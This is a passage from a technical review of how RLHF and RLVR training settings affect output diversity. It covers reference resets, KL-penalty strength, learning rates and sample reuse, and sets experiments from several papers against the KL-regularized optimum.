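The remedy that Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose is to move the anchor. A penalty towards the original model must be weak if the policy is to improve much, and a weak penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. They instead penalize distance from the most recent policy, solve that easier problem, make the solution the new reference and repeat. Because each round asks for only a small improvement, the penalty can be strong throughout. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be

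$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is a reward-tilted policy of strength $t/\beta$. The method would therefore follow the path that defines zero excess sharpening at equal KL, and equally rewarded responses would keep their original odds relative to each other. In the milder example above, training reached a reward of 0.99 in 520 steps when the reference was reset every 10 steps, and in 2,911 steps when it was reset every 100.

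In practice, rounds stop short of their optimum, and the errors accumulate. The guarantee requires each round's policy to be within a small KL of that round's target, and this limit shrinks faster than the inverse square of the number of rounds. With ten rounds and the reference model from the worst-case example, the limit is about 0.000008 nats. If every round stays within its limit, then on most prompts the policy gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. Huang, Jiang and colleagues contrast this with common practice, where developers take only a few gradient steps per batch and often omit the penalty. Some training recipes, including the one for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, do reset the reference periodically.

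Their analysis also qualifies the earlier conclusion about sample reuse. For policies that are a softmax over fixed features, they prove that many unclipped passes over one batch are safe if the batch is large enough and the penalty for moving away from the latest policy is strong enough to keep the probability ratios bounded. Similarly, a large $m$ and a large $\beta$ offset a large $k$ in the two-response model. In their analysis, clipping limits the influence of extreme ratios on the estimate. They leave open whether clipping alone could prevent collapse.

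The guarantee covers only the combined probability of all the best responses, so a policy that collapsed onto one of them would still satisfy it. With resets, the penalty and the KL in the training log measure distance from the previous round's policy. This KL can stay small while the distance from the original model grows each round, so comparisons at equal KL require measuring that distance separately.

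## Tests of whether trained policies reach the optimum

The learning rate, the optimizer and the number of passes over each batch can change the final policy only if real runs do not reach the KL-regularized optimum. Nobody can compute that optimum directly for a full-sized language model, but an easy indirect check is to raise the KL coefficient. This moves the optimum back towards the reference model, so some of the lost diversity should return.

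### Raising the penalty

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used PPO at $\beta=0.05$ to train LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts. The reference was the same model after supervised fine-tuning on example summaries. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured the diversity of each set in three ways. The first counts distinct runs of one to five words, corrected for length. The second converts the summaries to vectors and takes one minus their average cosine similarity. The third uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and counts contradictions as diversity. RLHF lowered the word-run and vector scores well below the reference model's but hardly changed the contradiction score.

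Kirk and colleagues then trained at penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Stronger penalties gave summaries that GPT-4 generally rated lower, as one would expect. The summaries also became less diverse, for the same post and across different posts. The paper reports these results in charts, not tables, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Strictly, the optimum doesn't have to gain entropy at every step as the penalty grows. With $\lambda=1/\beta$,

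$$\frac{dH(\pi_\lambda)}{d\lambda}=-\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r,\log\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r).$$

If the reward favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely, the covariance is negative, and a weak tilt can raise entropy. But under a very strong penalty, the optimal policy is close to the reference model, which was much more diverse than the RLHF policy trained with a coefficient of 0.05. A coefficient of 1 is probably strong enough to keep the optimum close to the reference. If the scores of the reference model's summaries of one post had a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the optimum would lie $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference, which is half a nat at $\beta=1$. The runs with strong penalties therefore probably ended up less diverse than their optimum.

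Kirk and colleagues leave the cause open. Noise can't be the only cause, because the drift it produces in the two-response model shrinks as $\beta$ grows. Overshooting is another possible cause. PPO computes the penalty once, when the policy generates the responses, and reuses that value in every pass over the batch. In the two-response model, $k$ passes then multiply the distance $d$ from the reference by $1-2k\alpha\beta v$. Once $k\alpha\beta v$ exceeds 1, each batch leaves the policy farther from the reference than before. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 makes $k\alpha\beta v$ twenty times larger. Kirk and colleagues took four passes over each batch of 256 responses, but they also used Adam and normalized the advantages. Both keep the step length from growing with $\beta$, so overshooting is at best a partial explanation.

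Updates should shrink toward zero as the policy nears the optimum. Normalizing the advantages prevents this, because dividing by their standard deviation scales the value model's remaining errors back up to full size, so the policy keeps moving.

The learning rate may also keep policies from reaching the optimum. Kirk and colleagues tried five rates between $1.5\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ and kept $1.5\times10^{-5}$, which gave the highest reward on validation data. That is five times the rate Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used for the same kind of summaries. Kirk and colleagues describe only one such search for RLHF, rather than one for each coefficient $\beta$, and a rate that suits $\beta=0.05$ may not suit $\beta=1$.

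Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, spent months tuning PPO for a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, settled on a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.2, and then varied only that coefficient. The mean reward was −2.13 at 0.4 and −1.85 at 0.2. The optimum's mean reward can only go up as $\beta$ falls, but the trained policies' mean reward dropped to −2.77 at 0.1 and −2.86 with no penalty. The unpenalized run clearly missed its optimum, since its objective is mean reward alone and the policy trained at 0.2 scored a full point higher. Mukobi and colleagues blame unstable training at low coefficients. In a wider sweep of settings, 37% of their PPO runs diverged.

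### Where a stronger penalty did help

Not every sweep reproduces the anomaly. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also used PPO with the penalty in the reward. On Google's Gemma-2B, ordinary RLHF cut the share of distinct word runs among ten summaries of the same post from 0.40 to 0.21. When they raised $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075, diversity rose and reward fell, as the optimum predicts. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 also helped, but less. (Their main proposal, a bonus for text that a small auxiliary network fails to predict, changes the reward and with it the optimum, so it doesn't test whether PPO reaches a given target.)

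Kirk and colleagues tested no penalty coefficients between 0.05 and 0.5. Perhaps a slightly stronger penalty restores diversity and a much stronger one disrupts training. That would explain most of the disagreement between the two studies, but not Kirk and colleagues' results for coefficients from 0.01 to 0.05. Both studies compare runs by coefficient rather than by the KL they reached.

The other favourable result comes from Mukobi and colleagues' alternative to PPO. For each prompt, the method samples 16 responses and takes one supervised training step on the one with the highest reward. The loss also includes a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which reverses the direction of the KL divergence used in RLHF. With no penalty, the model earned the highest reward, but its replies became nearly identical. With $\beta = 0.35$, it earned slightly less reward, and its replies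 stayed about as varied as the untrained model's.

This method has a different optimum, which is easy to derive. If the kept responses have next-token distribution $q$ after some piece of text, the loss there is, up to a constant, $-\sum_y\big(q(y)+\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\log\pi(y)$, and its minimum is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{q(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1+\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.35$, every next token keeps at least 26% of its reference probability, however low its reward, whereas the RLHF optimum has no such floor. The diversity measures also differ. Mukobi and colleagues compared pairs of replies to prompts from the same dataset, which mainly detects a model that gives the same answer to different prompts, while Kirk and colleagues compared replies to a single prompt. The SuperHF result therefore shows that a penalty can preserve diversity, but it is weak evidence about whether PPO reaches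 its own target.

### Measuring the distance to the target

A more direct test estimates the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Both directions are worth estimating because they are sensitive to different errors. Suppose $\pi^*$ assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two kinds of response, and $\pi$ assigns them 0.9999 and 0.0001. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which RLHF minimizes, is only 0.10 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ is 0.60. As a rough guide, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ is the larger of the two when the policy is too narrow, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is larger when it is too broad.

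Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, worked out how to estimate both. Write the target as $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\phi/Z$, where $\phi=e^{r/\beta}$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\phi}\Big]+\log Z,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\phi}{\pi}\Big]-\log Z.$$

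Every term except $\log Z$ is an average over samples. To estimate $\log Z$, one can draw $K$ responses from any convenient model, weight each by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\phi$ divided by its probability under that model, and take the logarithm of the mean weight. On average, this estimate is below $\log Z$. If one of the $K$ responses is instead an exact sample from the target, the estimate is on average above $\log Z$. The two bounds converge as $K$ grows. Zhao and colleagues tighten them further by discarding unpromising responses partway through generation.

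The method needs exact samples from the target, so the tests use tasks where such samples can be drawn. In one, a small story-writing model should produce toxic stories, and $\phi$ is a classifier's probability that a story is toxic. This is the KL-regularized problem with reward $\log\phi$ and $\beta=1$. Drawing stories from the original model and keeping each with probability $\phi$ gives exact samples, but slowly. In a similar task, GPT-2 Medium should write one-star reviews. In an infilling task, the model writes 15 tokens that should lead into a given continuation.

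They compared PPO with two kinds of method. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains the policy to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. The contrastive method freezes the original model and learns a function that reweights the model's next-token probabilities according to how promising the text looks so far. Each cell gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ followed by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$.

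| Task | PPO | DPG | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Infilling | 19.4 / 14.1 | 13.3 / 4.9 | 23.9 / 8.9 |

No method reached the target on any of the three tasks. On toxic stories, PPO came closest in the direction it optimizes, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, but did worse than DPG and the contrastive method in the other, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. This looks like excess concentration, where the policy has dropped part of the target. The other two tasks don't show this pattern. On reviews, PPO trailed in both directions, with a large spread between runs (±0.31 and ±0.20). On infilling, its larger error was in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so it often wrote text that is very unlikely under the target.

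### A world with a known optimum

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a setting small enough that the target could be computed exactly. A hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step, generates streams from six symbols, grouped into three classes of two. One hidden variable influences which class appears next, and another influences which member of the class appears. The reference model is a four-layer transformer trained to predict these streams to within 0.0005 nats of the best possible loss.

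At certain points a marker then signals that the network should choose a symbol. The reward is 1 if the symbol's class matches the hidden state and 0 otherwise, so both symbols in a class always earn the same reward. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds between them, which vary with the history the network has read. Li and colleagues plot the trained policy's log-odds against the reference model's over many histories and fit a line. At the optimum the line has slope 1 and passes through zero. A slope above 1 means the policy exaggerates the reference model's preferences. A slope near 0 with a large offset means it picks the same symbol whatever the history.

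They trained for 5,000 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. They used GRPO with eight sampled answers per group and also the exact gradient of the objective, which they could compute because there are only six possible answers. Their GRPO, unlike common implementations, penalizes the exact $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At $\beta\ge0.04$ the slopes were 0.996 to 1.004 with the exact gradient and 0.96 to 0.99 with GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of ranked answers instead of sampling its own, gave slopes of 0.93 to 1.02.

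These slopes concern only equally rewarded answers. The trained networks' odds between right and wrong classes matched the optimum for $\beta\ge0.1$. At smaller coefficients, the networks stopped once the reward had saturated, so these odds were less extreme than at the optimum and the policies were, in that respect, less concentrated.

With no penalty, policy gradients collapsed each class onto a single symbol. The slope fell to 0.43 with GRPO and 0.12 with the exact gradient, and the offset reached 4.6 to 6.1 nats, which multiplies the odds of that symbol by 100 to 450. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO changes from one behaviour to the other between $\beta=0.003$ and $\beta=0.02$. Li and colleagues note that earlier recipes for verifiable rewards used $\beta=0.04$ and $\beta=0.001$, on either side of this range, and that most current ones use no penalty.

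### Why the unpenalized policy collapses

Part of the mechanism is the one already described for exact gradients, in which the likelier of two good answers gains faster. Let $d$ be the log-odds between the two members of a class, $p$ the probability of the class and $A$ its advantage. The softmax gradient pushes the members apart at a rate

$$pA\big[\sigma(d)-\sigma(-d)\big]=pA\tanh(d/2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If every history had its own parameters, each would strengthen its existing preference and the slope would climb above 1, roughly with the logarithm of training time. The natural policy gradient wouldn't do this. With exact gradients it moves along the reward-tilted path and keeps the slope at 1.

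Because a neural network shares its parameters between histories, an update that favours symbol 1 after one history also favours it a little after the others. At the reference model these effects cancel, but the balance is unstable, and any small asymmetry in the network grows exponentially while the reward is still improving. In the small transformers, this shift, which is shared across histories, grows about 10,000 times faster than the separate preferences do. The GRPO runs show both stages, as the slope peaks at 1.09 to 1.18 after 125 to 250 steps and drops below 1 by step 425, and the reward saturates between steps 525 and 625.

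Parameter sharing also explains why a small penalty is enough. In the two-response model, the penalty's pull towards the reference almost vanishes once the policy has collapsed. In a shared network, the reference model makes the winning symbol very unlikely after some histories. The penalty still pulls strongly there, and because the histories share parameters, this also moves the policy back towards the reference after the others.

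### Which settings change the outcome

Li and colleagues changed the unpenalized runs one element at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient instead of sampled answers | More complete collapse |
| SGD instead of AdamW | Collapse, more slowly |
| A tenth of the learning rate | Reward saturates eight times later; slope still falls to 0.50–0.60 |
| Low-rank adapters (training only small added matrices) | Collapse in nine of nine runs |
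| Eight further seeds for each of three pretrained networks, with GRPO and with the exact gradient | Collapse in 48 of 48 runs |
| Training only the output layer | No collapse within 5,000 steps |

Sampling noise doesn't cause the collapse, which is worse without it. Neither Adam's normalization nor a large learning rate is necessary for the collapse. At the usual rate, the slope ended between 0.39 and 0.51 across seeds, so the slower runs finished slightly closer to the reference, but they may also have had less training after the reward saturated. In this world, the optimizer and learning rate mostly affect how quickly the collapse happens.

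Noise mattered where the collapse was slow. For one class in one pretrained network, the exact gradient chose the same symbol every time, but two of the eight GRPO seeds settled on the other one. In two other worlds, where the shared shift is only 10 to 50 times faster than the separate preferences, the result depended on the pretrained network. Final slopes ranged from 0.66 to 2.04 across networks but differed by at most 0.26 between seeds of the same network.

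Li and colleagues compared penalized and unpenalized runs at the same measured KL from the reference model. Penalized runs with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 ended about 0.38 nats from the reference. When unpenalized AdamW runs reached that KL, they already agreed less with the reference model's choice within each class than any penalized run did. So two policies at the same KL can treat equally good answers differently, and here the difference comes from the penalty. Li and colleagues did not make the same comparison between learning rates or optimizers.

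### The same test in a language model

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, open models from Alibaba. The model reads a long stream written in six letters, and GRPO rewards it for naming a letter from the right class. They trained low-rank adapters with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Without a penalty, the policy sharpened, amplifying its own preferences ten to twenty times as measured by the slope, but it never collapsed onto one letter per class. Li and colleagues can't yet explain why a pretrained language model and a small transformer depart in opposite directions.

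With $\beta\ge0.3$ the slope returned to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps, but with $\beta=0.04$ it was still between 6 and 9 at that point. A slope of 6 turns a 3-to-1 preference between two equally good letters into one of about 700 to 1. In the run that continued past 1,000 steps, the slope returned to 1 only between steps 4,000 and 10,000. Reward saturates far sooner, after roughly 300 steps in the unpenalized run. A developer who stops training when the reward curve flattens could therefore keep a policy far sharper than the optimum of its objective, which longer training would have corrected.

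The size of this temporary overshoot depended on how the program computed the gradient. At $\beta=0.04$ the slope was 9.4 with GRPO, 4.5 with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and 3.2 with the exact gradient. All three have the same optimal odds between equally rewarded letters. Most of the gap between GRPO and the exact gradient comes from the division, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

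## Experiments that vary the learning rate

In Li and colleagues' small world, cutting the learning rate to a tenth delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In larger models, a higher rate may only move the policy along the same path sooner, or it may leave the policy more concentrated than its distance from the reference model requires. A plot of entropy against training steps looks the same in both cases.

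### Two KL divergences

Papers on this subject plot two quantities as KL. The first, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the distance from the policy at the start of training, which earlier sections call the measured KL. The second, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})$, is the distance between successive policies.

The learning rate controls the second directly. For a small parameter change $\Delta$,

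$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly parameter changes alter the policy's probabilities. An optimizer step is $\Delta=\eta u$, where $u$ is the gradient under SGD and the normalized gradient average under Adam. The KL of one step is therefore about $\tfrac12\eta^2u^\top Fu$, and doubling the learning rate quadruples it.

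The KL to the reference also depends on how many steps the run takes and whether they move the policy in the same direction. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses and each update shifts their log-odds by 0.01. The KL between successive policies is then about 0.0000125 nats. A hundred updates in the same direction put the policy 0.11 nats from the reference, about ninety times the 0.00125 nats that a hundred updates in random directions typically produce.

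Comparing learning rates at the same step count confounds progress with noise. After $n$ steps, the movement common to all steps grows like $n\eta$, while the variance of the random part grows like $n\eta^2$. Under SGD, a run at a tenth of the rate needs ten times as many steps to make the same progress, and it ends with a tenth of the noise variance. If both runs stop at the same step, the faster one has made ten times the progress and accumulated a hundred times the noise variance, so the comparison can't show whether progress or noise lowered its entropy.

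### Sweeps at equal step

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 repeat the same training at several learning rates. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) varies the rate for PPO, and *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) varies it for GRPO. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) uses RLOO, mostly with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives every response the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn.

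| Study | Model and task | Learning rates | KL penalty | Measured | Runs compared at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic puzzles | $10^{-6}$ and a higher rate | In the reward | Entropy, accuracy | Equal step |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, school mathematics | $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ | None listed | Entropy, accuracy | Equal step |
| Çağatan and Akgün | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, Reddit summaries | $5\times10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | None in the sweep; 0.05 in separate runs at $10^{-6}$ | Reward, entropy bonus, both KLs | Equal step |
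| Huang, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, school mathematics | Several, with SGD | None | Entropy | Equal step |

In Lian's PPO runs, entropy fell faster at the higher learning rate, and accuracy rose faster but fluctuated more. Lian extends this finding to policy-gradient methods in general, but the sweep covered only PPO, not GRPO or DAPO (a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and lets probabilities rise further before clipping). An entropy bonus also raised the KL in the PPO runs, but the paper describes that KL inconsistently, as divergence from the reference policy in the text and as divergence between the new and old policies in the figure caption.

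Each of Hou's runs took 80 steps with Adam, on batches of 256 responses, with a single seed. Accuracy on held-out problems started at 0.423 and ended at 0.454 at the lowest rate ($3\times10^{-6}$), 0.526 at the middle rate ($10^{-5}$) and 0.372 at the highest. Token entropy started at 0.72 at the middle rate and ended at 0.143, while at the lowest rate it ended at 0.516. Under Adam, though, 80 steps at $3\times10^{-6}$ move the parameters about as far as 24 steps at $10^{-5}$, so the middle-rate run had moved its parameters more than three times as far as the run it is compared with.

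The run with the highest learning rate reached 0.478 by step 30 and then lost ten points, and its accuracy on sampled answers also fell. Mean reward never falls as a policy moves further along the reward-tilted path, so this run had probably left the path. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the policy became too sharp or too diffuse.

### Why lower entropy is not enough

A policy that learns to answer correctly can lose entropy without losing any variety among its correct answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, let $\rho$ be the probability of a correct response, $H^+$ the entropy among correct responses and $H^-$ the entropy among wrong ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues use the decomposition

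$$H(\pi)=h(\rho)+\rho H^++(1-\rho)H^-,$$

where $h(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$ is at most $\ln2$. In their GRPO runs on competition mathematics, the entropy among wrong responses was usually several times that among correct ones. Suppose $H^+$ is 20 nats and $H^-$ is 60. Raising accuracy from 30% to 60% then lowers the total from 48.6 to 36.7 nats, although the distribution within each group hasn't changed at all.

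Reward-tilted policies behave exactly this way when rewards are binary (right or wrong). A run can stay on the path, with no excess sharpening, and still have lower entropy than a slower run at every step. Huang, Yan and colleagues conclude that the entropies of two models trained by reinforcement learning can be compared only when the models have similar accuracy.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues that makes the same point. During RLVR training, performance $R$ and entropy $H$ follow

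$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

If the formula holds with the same $a$ and $b$ at every learning rate, the rate only sets how fast a run moves along the curve. Hou's numbers allow a rough check. The curve through the starting point and the end of the middle-rate run has $a=0.114$ and predicts an accuracy of 0.466 at an entropy of 0.516. The slowest run scored 0.454 at that entropy. The gap of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,024 questions. It is also in the opposite direction from the claim, since the slow run had slightly lower entropy than the curve predicts for its accuracy. Three points from one seed can't rule out a modest effect, and runs with equal accuracy can differ in KL, but these results give no sign that the middle rate did anything except move the run further along the curve.

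Lian's GRPO runs give a better hint of wasted KL, although they varied the number of responses per prompt, not the learning rate. In the two-response model, fewer samples have the same effect as a higher learning rate. Lian tried groups of two, four and eight responses. Smaller groups ended with higher KL from the reference and lower accuracy, though accuracy differed little between four and eight. The best achievable reward can only rise as KL increases, so a run with more KL and less reward than another must be further below the best trade-off. The results therefore fit a policy that wastes KL on noise. However, accuracy is not quite the training reward, which also scored the format of the answer.

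### With and without a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün kept most of the pipeline fixed and changed the regularizer. One arm added the usual KL penalty to the reward, with $\beta=0.05$, and the other added an entropy bonus, $-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the response length. They tried six bonus coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5, with one seed per configuration, and judged the summaries with GPT-4o-mini.

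With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for all three model sizes. The KL to the reference rose early in training and then more slowly, and the KL between successive policies stayed bounded. With the entropy bonus, every model overoptimized at learning rates near $10^{-6}$, meaning that the reward model's score rose while the summaries got worse. At $10^{-7}$ the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably, but the 2.8B model failed even at $5\times10^{-8}$, a twentieth of the rate that worked with the KL penalty.

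The objective explains much of this. Ignoring the division by length, the best policy under an entropy bonus is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which is the KL-regularized optimum with the reference model replaced by a uniform distribution over all strings. A model that writes readable English starts very far from that optimum, so optimizing the objective makes it keep drifting, and a lower learning rate only slows this drift. In the stable 1B and 6.9B runs, the KL to the reference kept growing roughly linearly, as one would expect if they were stable only because training ended early enough. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the 1B model also did about as well without an entropy bonus as with one.

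The KL between successive policies grew in these runs even though the learning rate decayed linearly and Adam limits the length of each step. Since $\eta^2$ was shrinking, the growth must have come from $u^\top Fu$. Either the same parameter movement changed the policy's probabilities more, or the updates pointed in more similar directions. Tightening PPO's clip range to $10^{-4}$ didn't stop the growth at 2.8B. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a KL penalty gets stronger as the policy drifts, whereas the entropy bonus gives more reward to responses that have become less likely, so nothing counteracts the drift.

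At 1B, the entropy bonus rose during the overoptimized runs and fell during the stable ones, so the high-rate policies became less concentrated as they moved further from the reference model. These runs therefore don't support the idea that a high learning rate sharpens a policy. By the identity from the first section, entropy and KL can rise together only if the policy's responses become much less likely under the reference model. Entropy-regularized training rewards higher entropy, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The KL-penalized runs would have been the relevant ones, but Çağatan and Akgün used only one learning rate for them.

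### Noise with nothing to learn

Huang, Yan and colleagues remove the confound with learning speed altogether. At each step the model writes responses, every response gets a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. The expected gradient is zero, yet the expected entropy falls. Where entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the update, with curvature at least $\mu$, they prove for SGD that

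$$\mathbb{E}[H(\pi_{k+1})]\le H(\pi_k)-\frac{\mu\,\eta^2}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,F,$$

where $m$ is the number of responses in the batch. At ten times the rate, the guaranteed loss per step is a hundred times larger. Entropy rose and fell from step to step in their runs but trended downward over the long run. It also trended downward when every response got a reward of −1. That punishes the likeliest responses most often, so most steps raise entropy, but the rarer steps that lower it do so by more.

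In the two-response model, the concavity condition holds only while the more likely response has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, one noisy step slightly raises the expected entropy, although a policy that takes many such steps still spends most of its time with one response's probability near 1.

This is the cleanest evidence that step size alone can concentrate a policy, but it doesn't show that a higher learning rate gives a sharper policy at equal KL. Noise adds to the KL from the reference at a rate that also scales with $\eta^2/m$. To a first approximation, then, each nat of KL from noise reduces entropy by the same amount at every learning rate, and two of these runs would trace the same curve on a plot of entropy against KL. The learning rate can affect entropy at equal KL only when a run could have used that KL to increase reward instead.

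Huang, Yan and colleagues ran a related experiment that does include a reward, training models with and without the usual noise-reducing baselines. The runs with baselines kept more entropy, although all runs eventually reached similar training reward. Because the rewards were similar, this difference in entropy is harder to attribute to learning speed than the differences in any of the equal-step sweeps.

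### The missing experiment

No sweep found so far compares learning rates at matched KL, for PPO or GRPO. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) comes closest. It compares PPO with another algorithm on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues, trains each at many KL coefficients, and plots final reward against KL from the starting model on held-out prompts. The two curves nearly coincide. The same plot for different learning rates, with entropy also measured, would supply most of the missing evidence.

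Each learning rate needs its own sweep of coefficients, because the useful range is hard to guess. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a GRPO variant at six values of $\beta$. On one task with $\beta=0.3$, the model's diversity score was 0.93, compared with 0.91 before training, and it solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On another task with the same coefficient, it solved only 21%. Runs with lower learning rates also need more steps, roughly in inverse proportion to the rate, and frequent checkpoints, so that each run gives a curve of entropy against KL.

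At each checkpoint, the experiment would sample perhaps 32 responses from the policy for every held-out prompt at temperature 1. Their log probabilities under the policy and the reference model give the entropy and KL for each prompt. The samples also directly measure how diverse the responses to each prompt are. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that this diversity was strongly correlated with entropy during GRPO training.

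The sweep also needs the reward-tilted policies as a standard. One can estimate their entropy and KL without training anything, by sampling from the reference model and weighting each response by $e^{\lambda r}$. This takes roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples per prompt, about 20 at 3 nats but 22,000 at 10, so the experiment should stay at low KL. With right-or-wrong rewards, the earlier split of KL into a necessary part and a surplus extends to policies that still make mistakes. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and the policy with probability $\rho$, the improvement by itself requires only

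$$\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{p}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-p}$$

nats. Going from 30% to 60% costs 0.19. If the measured KL on that prompt is 5 nats, the other 4.8 are surplus.

If the curves of entropy and reward against KL coincide for all learning rates, the learning rate affects only speed. If a higher rate gives lower entropy and lower reward at the same KL, it causes excess sharpening. Repeating the high-rate runs with larger batches would then test whether gradient noise is responsible. Under SGD, a batch five times larger should offset a learning rate five times higher. Under Adam, when noise dominates the gradient, the batch must be about 25 times larger, because Adam rescales a less noisy gradient to nearly the same step length. Running several seeds per setting would also help, because noise should push the policy towards different responses in different runs, while a deterministic bias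 should push it towards the same ones.

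## Experiments on reusing samples

Developers can also move a policy further on each batch by taking several optimizer steps at the same learning rate. They can go through the whole batch more than once, or split it into mini-batches and take one step on each. Either way, the later steps train on responses sampled from an older version of the policy. In the two-response model, $k$ passes over a batch had much the same effect as a learning rate $k$ times higher. That calculation doesn't cover mini-batches, where each step uses different responses.

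### The Skywork runs

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the most extensive reuse experiments on a language model found so far. They started from a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, and trained it with a variant of GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards. Each batch held 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, and the loss had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The baseline took one step per batch. After 2,700 batches, it solved 69.2% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 53.3% of those in the 2025 AIME, and 50.5% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench.

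He and colleagues then raised the number of steps per batch to two and four by both routes, and added three control runs.

| Steps per batch | Prompts per batch | Prompts per step | Passes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 64 | 64 | 1 | Gradual decline |
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 1 | Rapid collapse |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 2 | Rapid collapse |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 1 | Rapid collapse |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 4 | Rapid collapse |
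| 1 (control) | 32 | 32 | 1 | No early collapse |
| 1 (control) | 16 | 16 | 1 | No early collapse |
| 4 (control) | 256 | 64 | 1 | Rapid collapse |

With two or four steps on 64 prompts, entropy fell to very small values within a few batches, and test scores no longer improved consistently. The baseline learned more slowly but ended with higher scores. An entropy bonus that switches on below a target entropy prevented this drop in entropy in a four-step run and raised its scores.

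The noisier gradients of smaller mini-batches don't alone explain the collapse in the runs that split the batch. One-step controls with 32 and 16 prompts used as few responses per update as the split runs, but their entropy didn't collapse early, and their test scores eventually passed those of the split runs. These controls are weaker evidence about noise in general, because under Adam a noisier gradient hardly lengthens the step. That may be why one-step runs with 16, 32 and 64 prompts, and with 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt, all had similar entropy curves.

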